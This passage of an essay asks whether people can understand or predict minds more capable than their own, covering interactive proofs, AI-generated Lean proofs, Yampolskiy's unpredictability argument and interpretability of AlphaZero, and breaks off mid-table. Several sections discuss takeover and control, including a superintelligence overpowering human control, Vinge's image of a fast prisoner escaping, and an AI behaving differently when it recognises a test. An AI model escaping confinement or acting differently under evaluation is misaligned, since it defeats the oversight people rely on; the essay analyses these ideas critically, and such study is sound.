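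Other minds may well have the same restriction. If Tegmark is right that a region the size of our observable universe has only a finite number of possible arrangements, no mind inside it could hold an infinitely long proof. Some of reality might then be beyond every mind, contrary to what Deutsch hopes, but no other being would have an advantage over us. To refute Deutsch, Wolpert would need to show that physics allows a mind that can use a richer kind of mathematics.

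Wolpert notes that his own essay is a finite string of symbols and could therefore be missing something that would refute it. He replies that a mere possibility is no reason to reject an argument, giving the example that quantum mechanics allows a tiny chance of a lion appearing beside you on the sofa. This standard is sensible, but it applies equally to the possibility that reality contains things no symbols can describe.

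### An AI that explains its discoveries

Deutsch's argument applies to machines as well as to aliens. In September 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him whether a future language model would count as artificial general intelligence if it worked out a theory of quantum gravity, which would reconcile gravity with quantum mechanics, and explained its thinking. Deutsch agreed that it would, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. He agreed because he thinks human thought is mainly about choosing what to pursue, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. Proving a theorem on request would therefore not be enough, and the model would have to explain why it chose its problem as well as how it solved it.

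Deutsch did not expect a machine to pass soon. In December 2025 he told Angus Colwell of the Spectator (*David Deutsch*, 2025) that the AI industry was nowhere near general intelligence and that language models were not the way to get there. In the Sana interview he says that language models let him write perhaps twice as fast, but that the first sign of general intelligence would be a theory of it, not anything a machine did. This is hard to reconcile with his answer to Altman, in which a machine could show that it is an explainer before anyone has such a theory.

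If a machine did pass, Deutsch would regard it as a person whose explanations other people could learn. He sees no advantage in its faster hardware, because humans can use fast computers too. But using a computer speeds up a person's calculations much more than their understanding. A mind that thought a million times faster than a human would do about 2,700 years of human thinking in a day. People might be able to understand any part of that thinking they chose to study and still fall further behind.

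## Accepting results that nobody understands

People who cannot keep up with a faster mind may still be able to check its answers. Suppose a colour-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her, and a friend tells her one is red and the other green. She can test this without seeing the colours. She hides the balls behind her back, secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and holds them out again. The friend then says whether she swapped them.

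If the balls were identical, the friend could only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is one in 2²⁰, or one in 1,048,576. After 20 correct answers she can be almost certain that the balls differ, though they still look alike to her and she has not learned which one is red.

The test shows her only that her friend can tell the balls apart, not how he does it. If one ball has a scratch that only he has noticed, he could pass the test with two red balls.

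Computer scientists call this kind of exchange an interactive proof. A prover, who may be far more capable than the checker, answers questions that the checker picks at random, so a false claim would almost certainly lead to a wrong answer. The same method works for networks. Suppose the prover claims that two networks of a thousand points differ in structure, meaning that no relabelling of the points would turn one into the other. The checker repeatedly picks one of the two in secret, shuffles its labels and asks which it was. If the structures were the same, the shuffled copy could have come from either network, so the prover would have to guess. A prover who is right every time must be detecting a difference, but the checker may never learn what it is.

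In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that such conversations let a checker with limited time verify the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with limited memory, even if solving it would take longer than the age of the universe. Each limit is a fixed power of the size of the problem. A beginner could become almost certain that one player can force a win from a complicated position in the board game Hex, while learning almost nothing about how to play.

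### Proofs checked by machine

Mathematicians first argued about this seriously in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. They showed that a smallest map needing five colours would have to contain one of nearly two thousand patterns. They then used the computer to show that a map with any of these patterns could not be the smallest. People could follow the strategy, but nobody had worked through all the cases by hand.

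In *The Nature of Properly Human Mathematics*, the mathematical physicist David Ruelle (2022) gives this theorem as an example of a clear statement whose proof escapes human understanding. He says someone might check a long computer proof step by step and still not understand it as a whole. He also reports the view of the Fields medalist Pierre Deligne that a proof both ensures that a statement is true and helps people understand it by relating it to other statements.

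A proof checker such as Lean serves the first use. Lean is a language in which people or AI systems write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. For example, an author can define a number as even if it equals *k* + *k* for some whole number *k*. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the author writes the numbers as *k* + *k* and *m* + *m* and gives *k* + *m* as half of their sum. A small program called the kernel then confirms that the sum equals (*k* + *m*) + (*k* + *m*), using only the rules of logic and facts about addition that it has already checked.

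A long proof contains an enormous number of steps, and the proof checker's kernel checks them all in the same way. Its result doesn't show which steps contain the one new idea and which are routine.

Someone also has to check that the formal statement means what people think it means. In Lean, for instance, 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers, because there are no negative natural numbers. An author who forgot this could prove something other than what they intended. Fortunately, the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

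Authors can also leave gaps in a proof, on purpose or by accident. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Jun-Yong Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, describes two attempts to write the disproof in Lean. One automated system filled the gaps with placeholders that passed the checks but proved nothing. Another team finished only by assuming the two deepest results the argument needed.

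Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that bugs in Lean's kernel once let people prove that 0 = 1. But he notes that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed.

### The proofs of 2026

Aaronson, who works on the theory of quantum computing, was writing on 20 November 2026, the day the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic's models had proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis. The original hypothesis, from 1859, is that the number of primes up to *n* never differs from a certain smooth estimate by much more than √*n*. Among the first trillion whole numbers, about 37.6 billion are prime, and the estimate is off by only about 38,000.

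The hypothesis is now proved, but the proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would take about sixteen and a half years. Aaronson says that mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can explain the ideas and reconstruct them for themselves, and that this will probably take years.

Checking can be much quicker. On 18 October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The proof had been formalized in Lean a day later, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). Specialists could hardly read such a proof carefully in a day, let alone absorb it.

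Earlier that month, OpenAI had released 372 results at once. Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that at the time people had understood almost none of the proofs. One proof established the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof of the conjecture for as long as he had known her.

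She read the paper that night, and her messages to him appear on Aaronson's blog, *Shtetl-Optimized* (2026). The proof relied on a strange new recursive code that she called "some alien craziness", and she suspected that a more natural proof might exist. She also complained that the paper was horribly written and that its citations were often irrelevant. To find out what one component was for, she had to ask an AI model, which pieced the answer together from all over the text. Some of the difficulty she had on first reading therefore came from bad writing, which an editor can fix.

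People understood the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture much faster. The conjecture is about formulas that turn a string of bits into a probability. If such a formula never multiplies more than *d* bits together, and its value varies appreciably between inputs, then at least one bit must noticeably influence the result. The startup Physical Superintelligence used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove that this influence is at least about 1/*d*⁶.

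Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had already worked out what this implies for quantum computers. A quantum computer that looks at its data *T* times behaves like a formula of this kind in which *d* is at most 2*T*. An ordinary computer can imitate it by repeatedly reading the most influential remaining bit until the answer is nearly settled. So for yes-or-no questions about random data, a quantum computer cannot usually find the answer with exponentially fewer looks than an ordinary computer needs.

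The startup announced the proof on 6 November. Two days later, Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had gone over it and understood it, and that four of them had written an exposition. These four were well prepared, having proved a special case in August, according to Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026). Infobae adds that Lean had not checked the written paper and that one of the theorems relied on an earlier result that nobody had formalized, so the experts reviewed material that Lean did not.

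Aaronson had not yet understood the proof of his own conjecture, but he believed it because of the Lean certificate and because other people had understood it. Most people likewise accept most theorems by trusting someone else.

A proof that people can follow can also be wrong. In 2019 Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein published what seemed to be a proof of the same conjecture. They later retracted it because another mathematician had found an apparently fatal flaw in one lemma, according to an update to Aaronson's blog post *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*.

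### What mathematicians want from a proof

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that thousands of AI agents had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about fluids, in 88 hours. The Hindustan Times article *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods* says the 166-page paper contained little of the explanation mathematicians normally provide.

Three days later, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medallists (2026) protested in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding. They say that a solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight. Other mathematicians would discuss and simplify the solution until it was fit for a textbook. They fear that producing true-or-false answers ever faster will destroy fertile ground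 for new ideas.

A solution used to be good evidence of understanding because nobody could solve such problems without understanding them. If a machine can find a solution and people can accept it without understanding it, a solution is no longer good evidence that anyone understands the problem. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who also signed, compares the two situations to climbing Everest and being dropped on the summit.

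William Thurston, another Fields medallist, took the same view of mathematics in 1994, when he wrote that "what we are producing is human understanding" (quoted in Collas, 2026). Akshay Venkatesh worries in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that mathematicians will lose the direct experience of understanding. Someone who has never had that experience might not know what was missing.

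Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding is the goal but thinks mathematicians share the blame. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he points out that universities have long judged people by how many papers they publish. He says it would be strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently.

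The committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. STOC now requires each submission to include a video of an author explaining the work, though authors may still use AI. An author could read out an AI-written script, and viewers cannot interrupt a video with questions. Even so, the committee now expects authors to show that they understand their work and no longer accepts a correct proof as sufficient evidence.

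### Understanding in small steps

None of this settles what it takes for a person to understand a proof. In *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026), Xiu Li, a researcher at ByteDance, proposes that every thinker has a limit on how complex a single mental step can be, and understands something only by splitting it into steps within that limit. For example, few people can see at a glance what 47 × 36 is, but most can work out 47 × 30 = 1,410 and 47 × 6 = 282, and add them to get 1,692.

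A mind with a higher limit could take in at once what people have to split into steps. If something could not be split into small enough steps, people could check that it worked but never know why. Li calls this "Check-but-never-Know". His example is the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought the move was a mistake and later saw that it had been decisive. Even if they recognized this only from how the game went, the example doesn't show that they could never learn the reasons for the move.

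A proof can be hard to understand even if every step is small, as in Lean. A Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis might have millions of steps, and a patient student could check them all and still have no idea why the hypothesis is true. Ruelle says that working memory holds so few items that mathematicians give short names to complicated structures and think with the names. For example, the argument about imitating a quantum computer fits into a few sentences because the word "influence" stands for a longer definition. So a proof is easier to understand if its small steps combine into a few large ones, each of which the reader can break down when necessary.

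Li's explanation of where the limit comes from is also doubtful. He derives it from Landauer's principle, a law of physics under which erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. A brain running on 20 watts could therefore erase up to 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. At 50 characters a line and eight bits a character, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis comes to about 7 billion bits. By this standard a person could get through it in a trillionth of a second, so a shortage of energy is not what makes the proof hard for people.

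### A delay or a limit?

Some theorems have no proof short enough for a person to read. Ruelle traces this to the halting problem. Suppose a computer could calculate, from the length of any provable statement, a maximum length for its shortest proof. It could then tell whether a program stops by searching every proof up to that length for one showing that it does. No computer can do this for every program, so no computer can calculate such a maximum. The shortest proofs of some short statements must therefore be too long for any library to hold.

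A stronger set of axioms can make some of these proofs much shorter. Nobody knows whether any theorem that people care about lacks a readable proof. The theorems that AI systems have proved so far evidently have proofs short enough to write down, and the first proof found is often much longer than the shortest one.

The AI proofs that people have finished digesting did not take them long. Nine mathematicians published a readable account of the unit-distance disproof on the day OpenAI announced it, though they said that experts had first had to discuss, simplify and improve the argument. But the proofs that people finish first are bound to be the easier ones, so these quick successes are little evidence that anyone will understand 17.4 million lines of Lean. A few weeks of not understanding those lines is also little evidence that nobody ever will.

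A delay in understanding can also become a limit if results keep coming. If each of OpenAI's 372 results took four specialists a month, all of them would take 124 years of work, or one year for 124 people. Mathematicians could manage that once, but not every month. AI systems can help by writing better explanations, but people still need time to read them.

### When correct results are enough

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, does not find this troubling. In the other response that Proofs and Prompts published, he says that mathematicians have always used theorems they have not fully understood. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for instance, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. He calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury", and thinks a large number of machine proofs may be useful because it will force people to decide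 what is worth understanding.

The Riemann hypothesis supports him in one respect. Number theorists had spent decades proving results that begin "if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true", and those results now hold without the "if". One concerns a test for prime numbers. If a 100-digit number is not prime, the test is certain to show this after trying at most about 106,000 small numbers. People can rely on the test without having read any of the 17.4 million lines.

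A correct result is less useful when people wanted the method behind it. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of the conjecture VP ≠ VNP, which says that a quantity called the permanent has no efficient formula built from additions and multiplications. Aaronson explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that since the late 1970s people had regarded this as a warm-up for P ≠ NP, the claim that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve. Most experts already believed VP ≠ VNP, so learning that it is true hardly helps them prove P ≠ NP. An idea from one of the proofs might help, but somebody would have to understand it first, unless an AI system solves that problem too.

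Park makes a more practical case for keeping human experts. He says that automated systems eventually fail in ways their designers did not foresee, and that a country then needs people who can trace the failure. That is why water treatment plants employ engineers who understand water chemistry. Mathematicians take years to train, and recorded lectures cannot replace them, just as nobody would attempt heart surgery after watching videos of it. Yet he reports that George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics in 2026, and that Harvard cut its doctoral intake by more than half.

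Part of Park's case has weakened since he made it in July. He argued that proof checkers depend on human experts to translate mathematics into formal language, and pointed to the failed attempt to formalize the unit-distance disproof. But by October, the local smoothing proof had been formalized in Lean within a day. People still need to confirm that a formal statement matches what they meant, but a few experts can do this for a short statement. Checking therefore does not justify the large community of mathematicians Park wants. The better reason for one is that somebody has to decide which questions are worth asking and recognize when an answer is important.

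Park also worries about decisions outside mathematics, since AI models may advise governments and companies on military logistics or financial risk. He would require such systems to put the claims a decision depends on into a form a machine can check. He admits that a valid proof can still start from false premises or answer a badly specified question. A proof checker could confirm that a bridge will hold as long as no lorry weighs more than 40 tonnes, but someone would still have to find out what the lorries weigh.

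## Predicting a mind more capable than one's own

People can check a machine's answer only after it has given one. They would also like to predict what a superintelligence would do, but some writers think they never could. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, once tried to write about a human with artificially amplified intelligence. In a passage reproduced on the LessWrong page *Vingean uncertainty*, he recalls that the editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

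Vinge (1993) says in *Technological Singularity* that fiction writers who tried to extrapolate technology honestly "felt an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their stories millions of years ahead, but now even an empire of a few planets seemed to belong to a time when minds beyond ours would be in charge. Vinge thought the problem extended beyond fiction, and told Jayme Lynn Blaschke of Strange Horizons that the world after such minds appear is "intrinsically unknowable" to people living before it. In his own novels he avoided the problem by inventing regions of the galaxy where superhuman intelligence is impossible.

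Writers have some ways to make a character cleverer than themselves. A novelist can spend a week on a reply that the character gives at once, or let the character discover a theorem that someone else has already proved. But the novelist can't give the character a brilliant idea that nobody has had.

### Moves and outcomes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on the dangers of AI, thinks people can partly predict a mind more capable than their own. In *Belief in Intelligence*, a 2008 essay on the site Read the Sequences, he asks what it means to believe that the world chess champion Garry Kasparov is better than some other grandmaster. Yudkowsky doesn't play well enough to tell the two apart by their moves. He would guess that either player's next move would be the best one he could find himself, so his guess would be the same for both. But he expects Kasparov to win the game. Similarly,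 a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport through a strange city can't predict the turns but can be confident of reaching the airport.

*Vingean uncertainty* shows how odd this is with an example about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997. Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down a probability for each legal move, and a second machine, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with exactly those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both machines, yet you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A bizarre move is probably a blunder if RandomBlue made it, but if Deep Blue made it, you have probably missed something.

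Chess players put numbers on such forecasts with the Elo rating system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. For a gap of 400 points, this is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. For 800 points, it is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Each extra 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, from 10 to 1 to 100 to 1. The formula contains nothing about moves, so a spectator who had never learned the rules could use it.

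The formula also gives forecasts for players who have never met. If Anna is rated 400 points above Ben, and Ben 400 above Carl, Anna should score about 99 points in 100 games against Carl. The forecast could be wrong, because the formula treats skill as a single number and Carl's style might trouble Anna. The best chess programs have ratings roughly 800 points above the best human's, but those ratings come mostly from games between programs, so the gap is uncertain.

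### From the chessboard to the world

These forecasts depend on a known goal, a fixed game and a record of play. The visitor in the car has to know that the friend wants to reach the airport, plans well and knows the city. A chess rating is informative only after someone has played rated games, and it doesn't predict how well they play poker.

Some of a superintelligence's actions might meet all three conditions. Proving theorems in Lean has a clear goal and exact rules, and AI systems now have a record of proving famous conjectures. People can reasonably forecast that these systems will prove more without knowing how they will do it. The conditions are harder to meet outside mathematics.

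Developers choose how to train a system, but they may not know what goals it ends up with. They could still predict some of its behavior. *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of people finding a huge alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. They could infer that it was built to move energy around efficiently, even without knowing what the energy was for. Energy is useful for almost any purpose, so a capable mind would probably seek it whatever its goals, an idea known as instrumental convergence. But people couldn't predict from this alone how much energy it would take, or whether it would buy or seize it.

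In a comment quoted in *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019), Bostrom suggests that predicting the far future might only require working out what the people who create the first superintelligences will value, because they may be able to influence the machines' values. This approach works only if the machines end up with the values their makers intended.

The world also lacks the fixed boundaries of a game. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it will not reach out and upset the board. Some rules still hold outside games, such as the rule that ordinary chemical reactions will not turn lead into gold, however clever the chemist. But nobody has a comparable list of what is possible in software, finance or human psychology. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski points out that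 the cleverer side does not win every contest, using the example of a genius trying to get a cat into a carrier.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) sorts systems by how far people can check claims about them. Engineers can test some systems directly and others only in part. Other systems don't exist yet but are of a familiar kind, and regulators regularly approve such designs based on evidence from their predecessors. The paper puts superintelligence in the last group, systems without precedent. For these, people have only analogies, the history of comparable changes and theoretical arguments, so they can judge the reasoning behind a claim but can't check whether the claim is true.

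Whether superintelligence belongs in that group depends on how it arrives. If AI systems improve in small steps, each one will have a recent predecessor with a track record, and forecasting the next will be more like rating an improving chess player. If one system is far more capable than the last, the old record will be of little use.

### A proof that prediction is impossible

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, claims to prove that no one can precisely and consistently predict what a superintelligence will do, even knowing its goals. His proof is short:

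1. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
5. So no person can accurately predict its decisions.

The contradiction arises only if the person predicts every decision correctly, so the proof shows that everyone would get at least one wrong. Yampolskiy accepts that people could still do better than chance, and the paper's later title, listed in *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), limits the claim to predicting "All Actions". That allows for very good predictions. Someone who could guess each move of a stronger chess player with 99% accuracy would get all forty moves of a game right about two times in three. They could still be a much weaker player, since one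 bad move can lose a game.

The proof applies even less to easy tasks. A child who has learned the best moves in noughts and crosses can be sure of at least a draw against any opponent. *Vingean uncertainty* makes an exception for simple, closed domains like this, where people may already know the best play and no one can be superhuman.

The third premise looks false if people can run a copy. If engineers had an exact copy of a superintelligence's program, and the program involved no randomness, they could give the copy the same inputs and learn each decision in advance. They wouldn't need to be clever to do this, just as Turing's clerk could beat a grandmaster by following instructions on a card. Yampolskiy could reply that the engineers and their copy are together as smart as the superintelligence, but then his proof applies only to what people can predict without such help.

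Yampolskiy also cites the physicist Stephen Wolfram's view that no one can predict the complex behaviour of some programs without running them. Even if that is right, running a copy of such a program could still show what it will do. People may also be able to predict the broad pattern without predicting the details. He himself quotes research by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some such processes are predictable on a large scale, much as engineers can predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules.

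In practice, a copy would be of limited use because it would need the same inputs as the original. Engineers cannot give it next week's news or the questions that millions of users are about to ask. Barrett and colleagues add that an AI system might recognise that it was being tested and behave differently.

The same proof shows that a club player can't predict every move a grandmaster makes, so it isn't specific to superintelligence. Yudkowsky observes that an AI wouldn't have to be smarter than people to be unpredictable, if it searched among options that people find hard to handle.

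People can know something about all of a machine's possible actions without knowing which one it will take, so Yampolskiy's conclusion that completely safe AI will always be impossible does not follow. A chess program that can choose only from a list of legal moves will never make an illegal one, however surprising its play. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies the same idea to an AI that must approve its successor's design without knowing exactly what the successor will do. By Rice's theorem, which Yampolskiy cites, no single method can determine for every program whether its behavior has a given property, but engineers may still be able to build particular programs for which they can determine this. However, they have no definition of "safe" as precise as a list of legal moves.

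### Faster, more numerous or better

Yampolskiy's third premise also doesn't account for time. Someone who needed a century to work out what a machine decides in a second might eventually reach all the same decisions, but nobody would call the two equally capable. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence: speed, collective and quality.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. Vinge calls this "weak superhumanity" and thinks it would be enough to defeat any attempt to lock the machine up. He asks the reader to imagine being shut in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Over a few years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely find a way out. But a person could have had any of the machine's thoughts, so a historian with enough time could follow them all using human concepts.

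A collective superintelligence consists of many minds, organised so well that they greatly outperform any existing organisation. People might understand each member's work, but no one person could put it all together, as was true of the physicists who discovered the Higgs boson. Some group behaviour may be easier to predict than a single mind's. In the comment that Yampolskiy quotes, Bostrom expects economics to predict some of what competing superintelligences would do.

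A quality superintelligence thinks better than people do, not just faster or with more minds. Vinge calls something like this "strong superhumanity" and asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight. Of the three forms, only this one could reason in ways that human concepts can never capture.

A more capable mind might choose more wisely among ideas that people can also form, as a stronger chess player makes better moves with the same pieces. Or it might keep far more in mind at once than people can, in which case they could still follow its reasoning in small enough steps. People would face a conceptual barrier only if its thinking depended on concepts they cannot form.

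Vinge thinks that unaided human minds could not understand the world after superintelligence. In the Lightspeed interview *Vernor Vinge*, he says that Mark Twain, brought forward in a time machine, would understand the twenty-first century within a day or two, but that no one could ever explain it to a goldfish. He thinks superintelligence would put us in the goldfish's position. A friend of his in robotics objected that the future would be intelligible to anyone "riding the curve of increasing intelligence", and said that he intended to ride it. Vinge agrees that people with amplified minds could understand that future. This is the same answer as Deutsch's surgically attached organ of insight, and it likewise doesn't help people whose minds stay as they are.

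### Strategies nobody has thought of

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. Barrett and colleagues divide the argument into four claims:

1. Current techniques can produce a superintelligence.
2. Its goals would not be compatible with human survival.
3. It would overpower any attempt to control it.
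4. The first fatal failure would be final, so nobody could learn from it.

The third claim partly depends on what people can understand. In Barrett and colleagues' version, the superintelligence would understand us better than we understood it, and our concepts and imagination might be too limited to contain it. In an earlier passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky described the extreme case as an opponent that wins by methods people could not invent and would not understand even if they glimpsed them in advance.

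One reason to take this seriously is that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated what people in the twentieth could do, although both had the same kind of brain. A tenth-century general could not have defended a castle against a guided missile, or guessed that such a weapon was possible.

People with brains like the general's later learned the physics, so the example doesn't show that any concept is beyond human minds. The book's argument doesn't require that, because if the fourth claim is true, lacking a concept for a month could be as fatal as lacking it forever. But the missile depended on centuries of experiments, mines and factories as well as intelligence, and a superintelligence would need some substitute for them before it had any comparable advantage.

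The physicist Michael Nielsen calls it "ridiculous" to say that people could make no useful predictions about a world dominated by AI. In remarks that Yampolskiy quotes, he suggests starting with what the laws of physics rule out. The lack of any sign of visiting aliens may also be weak evidence that even the most capable minds cannot travel faster than light, because if they could, it would be harder to explain why nobody has come.

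Reviewers disagree about how well the book supports its claims. According to Lawfare's review, the central thesis remains unproven, and it is an open question whether a hostile AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* counts an AI's power to destroy humanity among the premises the book defends at length, but criticizes the book for leaving two other premises implicit and barely defending them.

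The critics are right that nobody has shown superintelligence to be permanently incomprehensible. Vinge says of the period after it arrives, "I have only analogies to point to", and in his goldfish analogy he assumes the gap between minds that it is supposed to illustrate. He also doesn't treat the future as completely opaque, since he predicts in the same essay that progress would speed up and that confinement would fail. Anyone who warns about superintelligence has to claim some knowledge of it. It is much easier to defend the weaker claim that a far more capable opponent would have some strategies people had not thought of, as every strong chess program already does.

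### Knowing that one does not understand

People who cannot understand a system may benefit from knowing that they can't. Barrett and colleagues propose that anyone responsible for approving an AI system should write down what they understand about it and keep a register of what they don't. For each gap, they would assess how well they understand it and whether their decision depends on understanding it.

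A manager may not know how a safety test works but may need only its result. Barrett and colleagues call this "felicitous ignorance", and it requires no action. If the decision depends on what the manager doesn't know, the manager must learn more, give good reasons for trusting someone who does understand, or not make the decision.

A small team spent twelve weeks trying the method on an imaginary company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people and whose chief executive wanted an AI agent to write the robots' software. Team members played the experts and the decision-maker. They could not justify using the agent as first proposed, so they turned to a more cautious decision, whether the company should pay for better controls and more evidence.

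Barrett and colleagues suggest that knowing about an inability to understand highly advanced AI may be useful in the same way. They recommend making decisions about unfamiliar systems in ways that increase understanding, such as deploying the systems gradually. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty against building superintelligence at all. Both proposals assume that people lack an understanding of advanced AI, but gradual deployment makes sense only if people can survive their early mistakes and learn from them.

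The trial is weak evidence that the method works, because the company was fictional and the team designed tests of the decision-maker's understanding but never ran them. A register of gaps can also list only the gaps that someone has noticed. When RobotCorp's team considered whether they were asking the right question, they wrote "None identified" in their register. Just below it, they recorded an uneasy feeling that their collective imagination might have missed some of the ways the system could fail.

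## Concepts in AI systems that people may lack

If RobotCorp's team did miss a way for their system to fail, someone could probably have explained it to them in a few minutes. Most ideas that nobody has had are like this. Hardly anyone put wheels on suitcases until the 1970s, though both wheels and suitcases were easy to understand. But no explanation would help people grasp an idea that was closed to human minds in McGinn's sense.

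Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, make a similar distinction for AI. An AI system may propose a line of research that scientists were unlikely to think of, but they can judge it like any other idea once the system has stated it. Similarly, people can understand what a mermaid is the first time they hear of one, because they already know about women and fish. Pierucci and colleagues ask whether AI systems also use concepts that people lack and could not build from the ones they have.

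This is easier to investigate in an AI system than in a bat or an extraterrestrial, because researchers can record everything that happens inside a trained network and change any part of it. They call this research interpretability.

### Concepts as directions

A neural network consists of many simple units. Each unit calculates a number, its activation, from the activations of the units before it. Training adjusts these calculations until the network gives good answers. Nobody decides what any unit should stand for, and a single concept usually involves many units.

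Researchers therefore look for concepts as directions. A direction is a list of weights, one for each unit. To score a case, they multiply each unit's activation by its weight and add the results. Suppose a chess network has three units. In two positions where the king is in danger, their activations are (3, 1, 5) and (6, 4, 2). In two positions where the king is safe, they are (2, 3, 5) and (5, 7, 2). No single unit separates the dangerous positions from the safe ones. The first unit, for example, has an activation of 3 in one of the dangerous positions and 5 in one of the safe ones. But with the weights 1, −1 and 0, both dangerous positions score 2, while the safe ones score −1 and −2.

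The three activations are like the coordinates of a point in space, and the score rises as the point moves in a particular direction. A real network may have thousands of units in a layer, but the arithmetic is the same.

A direction that sorts cases correctly might still play no part in what the network does. Researchers test this by changing the activations and observing how the network's behavior changes. Pierucci and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing a direction linked to refusing requests made language models refuse much less often, and adding it made them refuse more. However, not every concept is a single direction. For example, other researchers have found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle.

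### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's activations, although the program had never seen a human game. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked in the program for concepts that people did not have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

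Before it moves, AlphaZero works through many possible continuations and rates them. Schut and colleagues compared its highest-rated continuation with inferior ones, without starting from a list of chess ideas. They then used a computer to find a direction in AlphaZero's internal activations that scored higher at each step of the best continuation than at the same step of the others, using as few units as possible. For example, if the best plan gradually brought White's pieces to better squares, a direction for well-placed pieces would fit.

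The researchers used positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. With that gap, the stronger version is expected to score about 61% against the weaker one. AlphaZero gained this advantage late in its training, so whatever it had learned was unlikely to be elementary.

This produced far more directions than anyone could teach, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The first kept only concepts that another network could learn. Their student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version in positions involving the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Students trained this way improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

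The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to reconstruct each remaining direction from activation patterns typical of AlphaZero's games, and then from patterns typical of human grandmasters' games. They kept a direction only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the closer match, which removed another 27.1%. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

The novelty filter can show that a concept is missing from human games, but not that people are unable to understand it. The first filter favours concepts that are easy to learn, at least for a network. The method was therefore a good way to find ideas that people had not thought of, but not ideas that they are unable to understand.

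All four grandmasters held or had held a world championship title. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles involving the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

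| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
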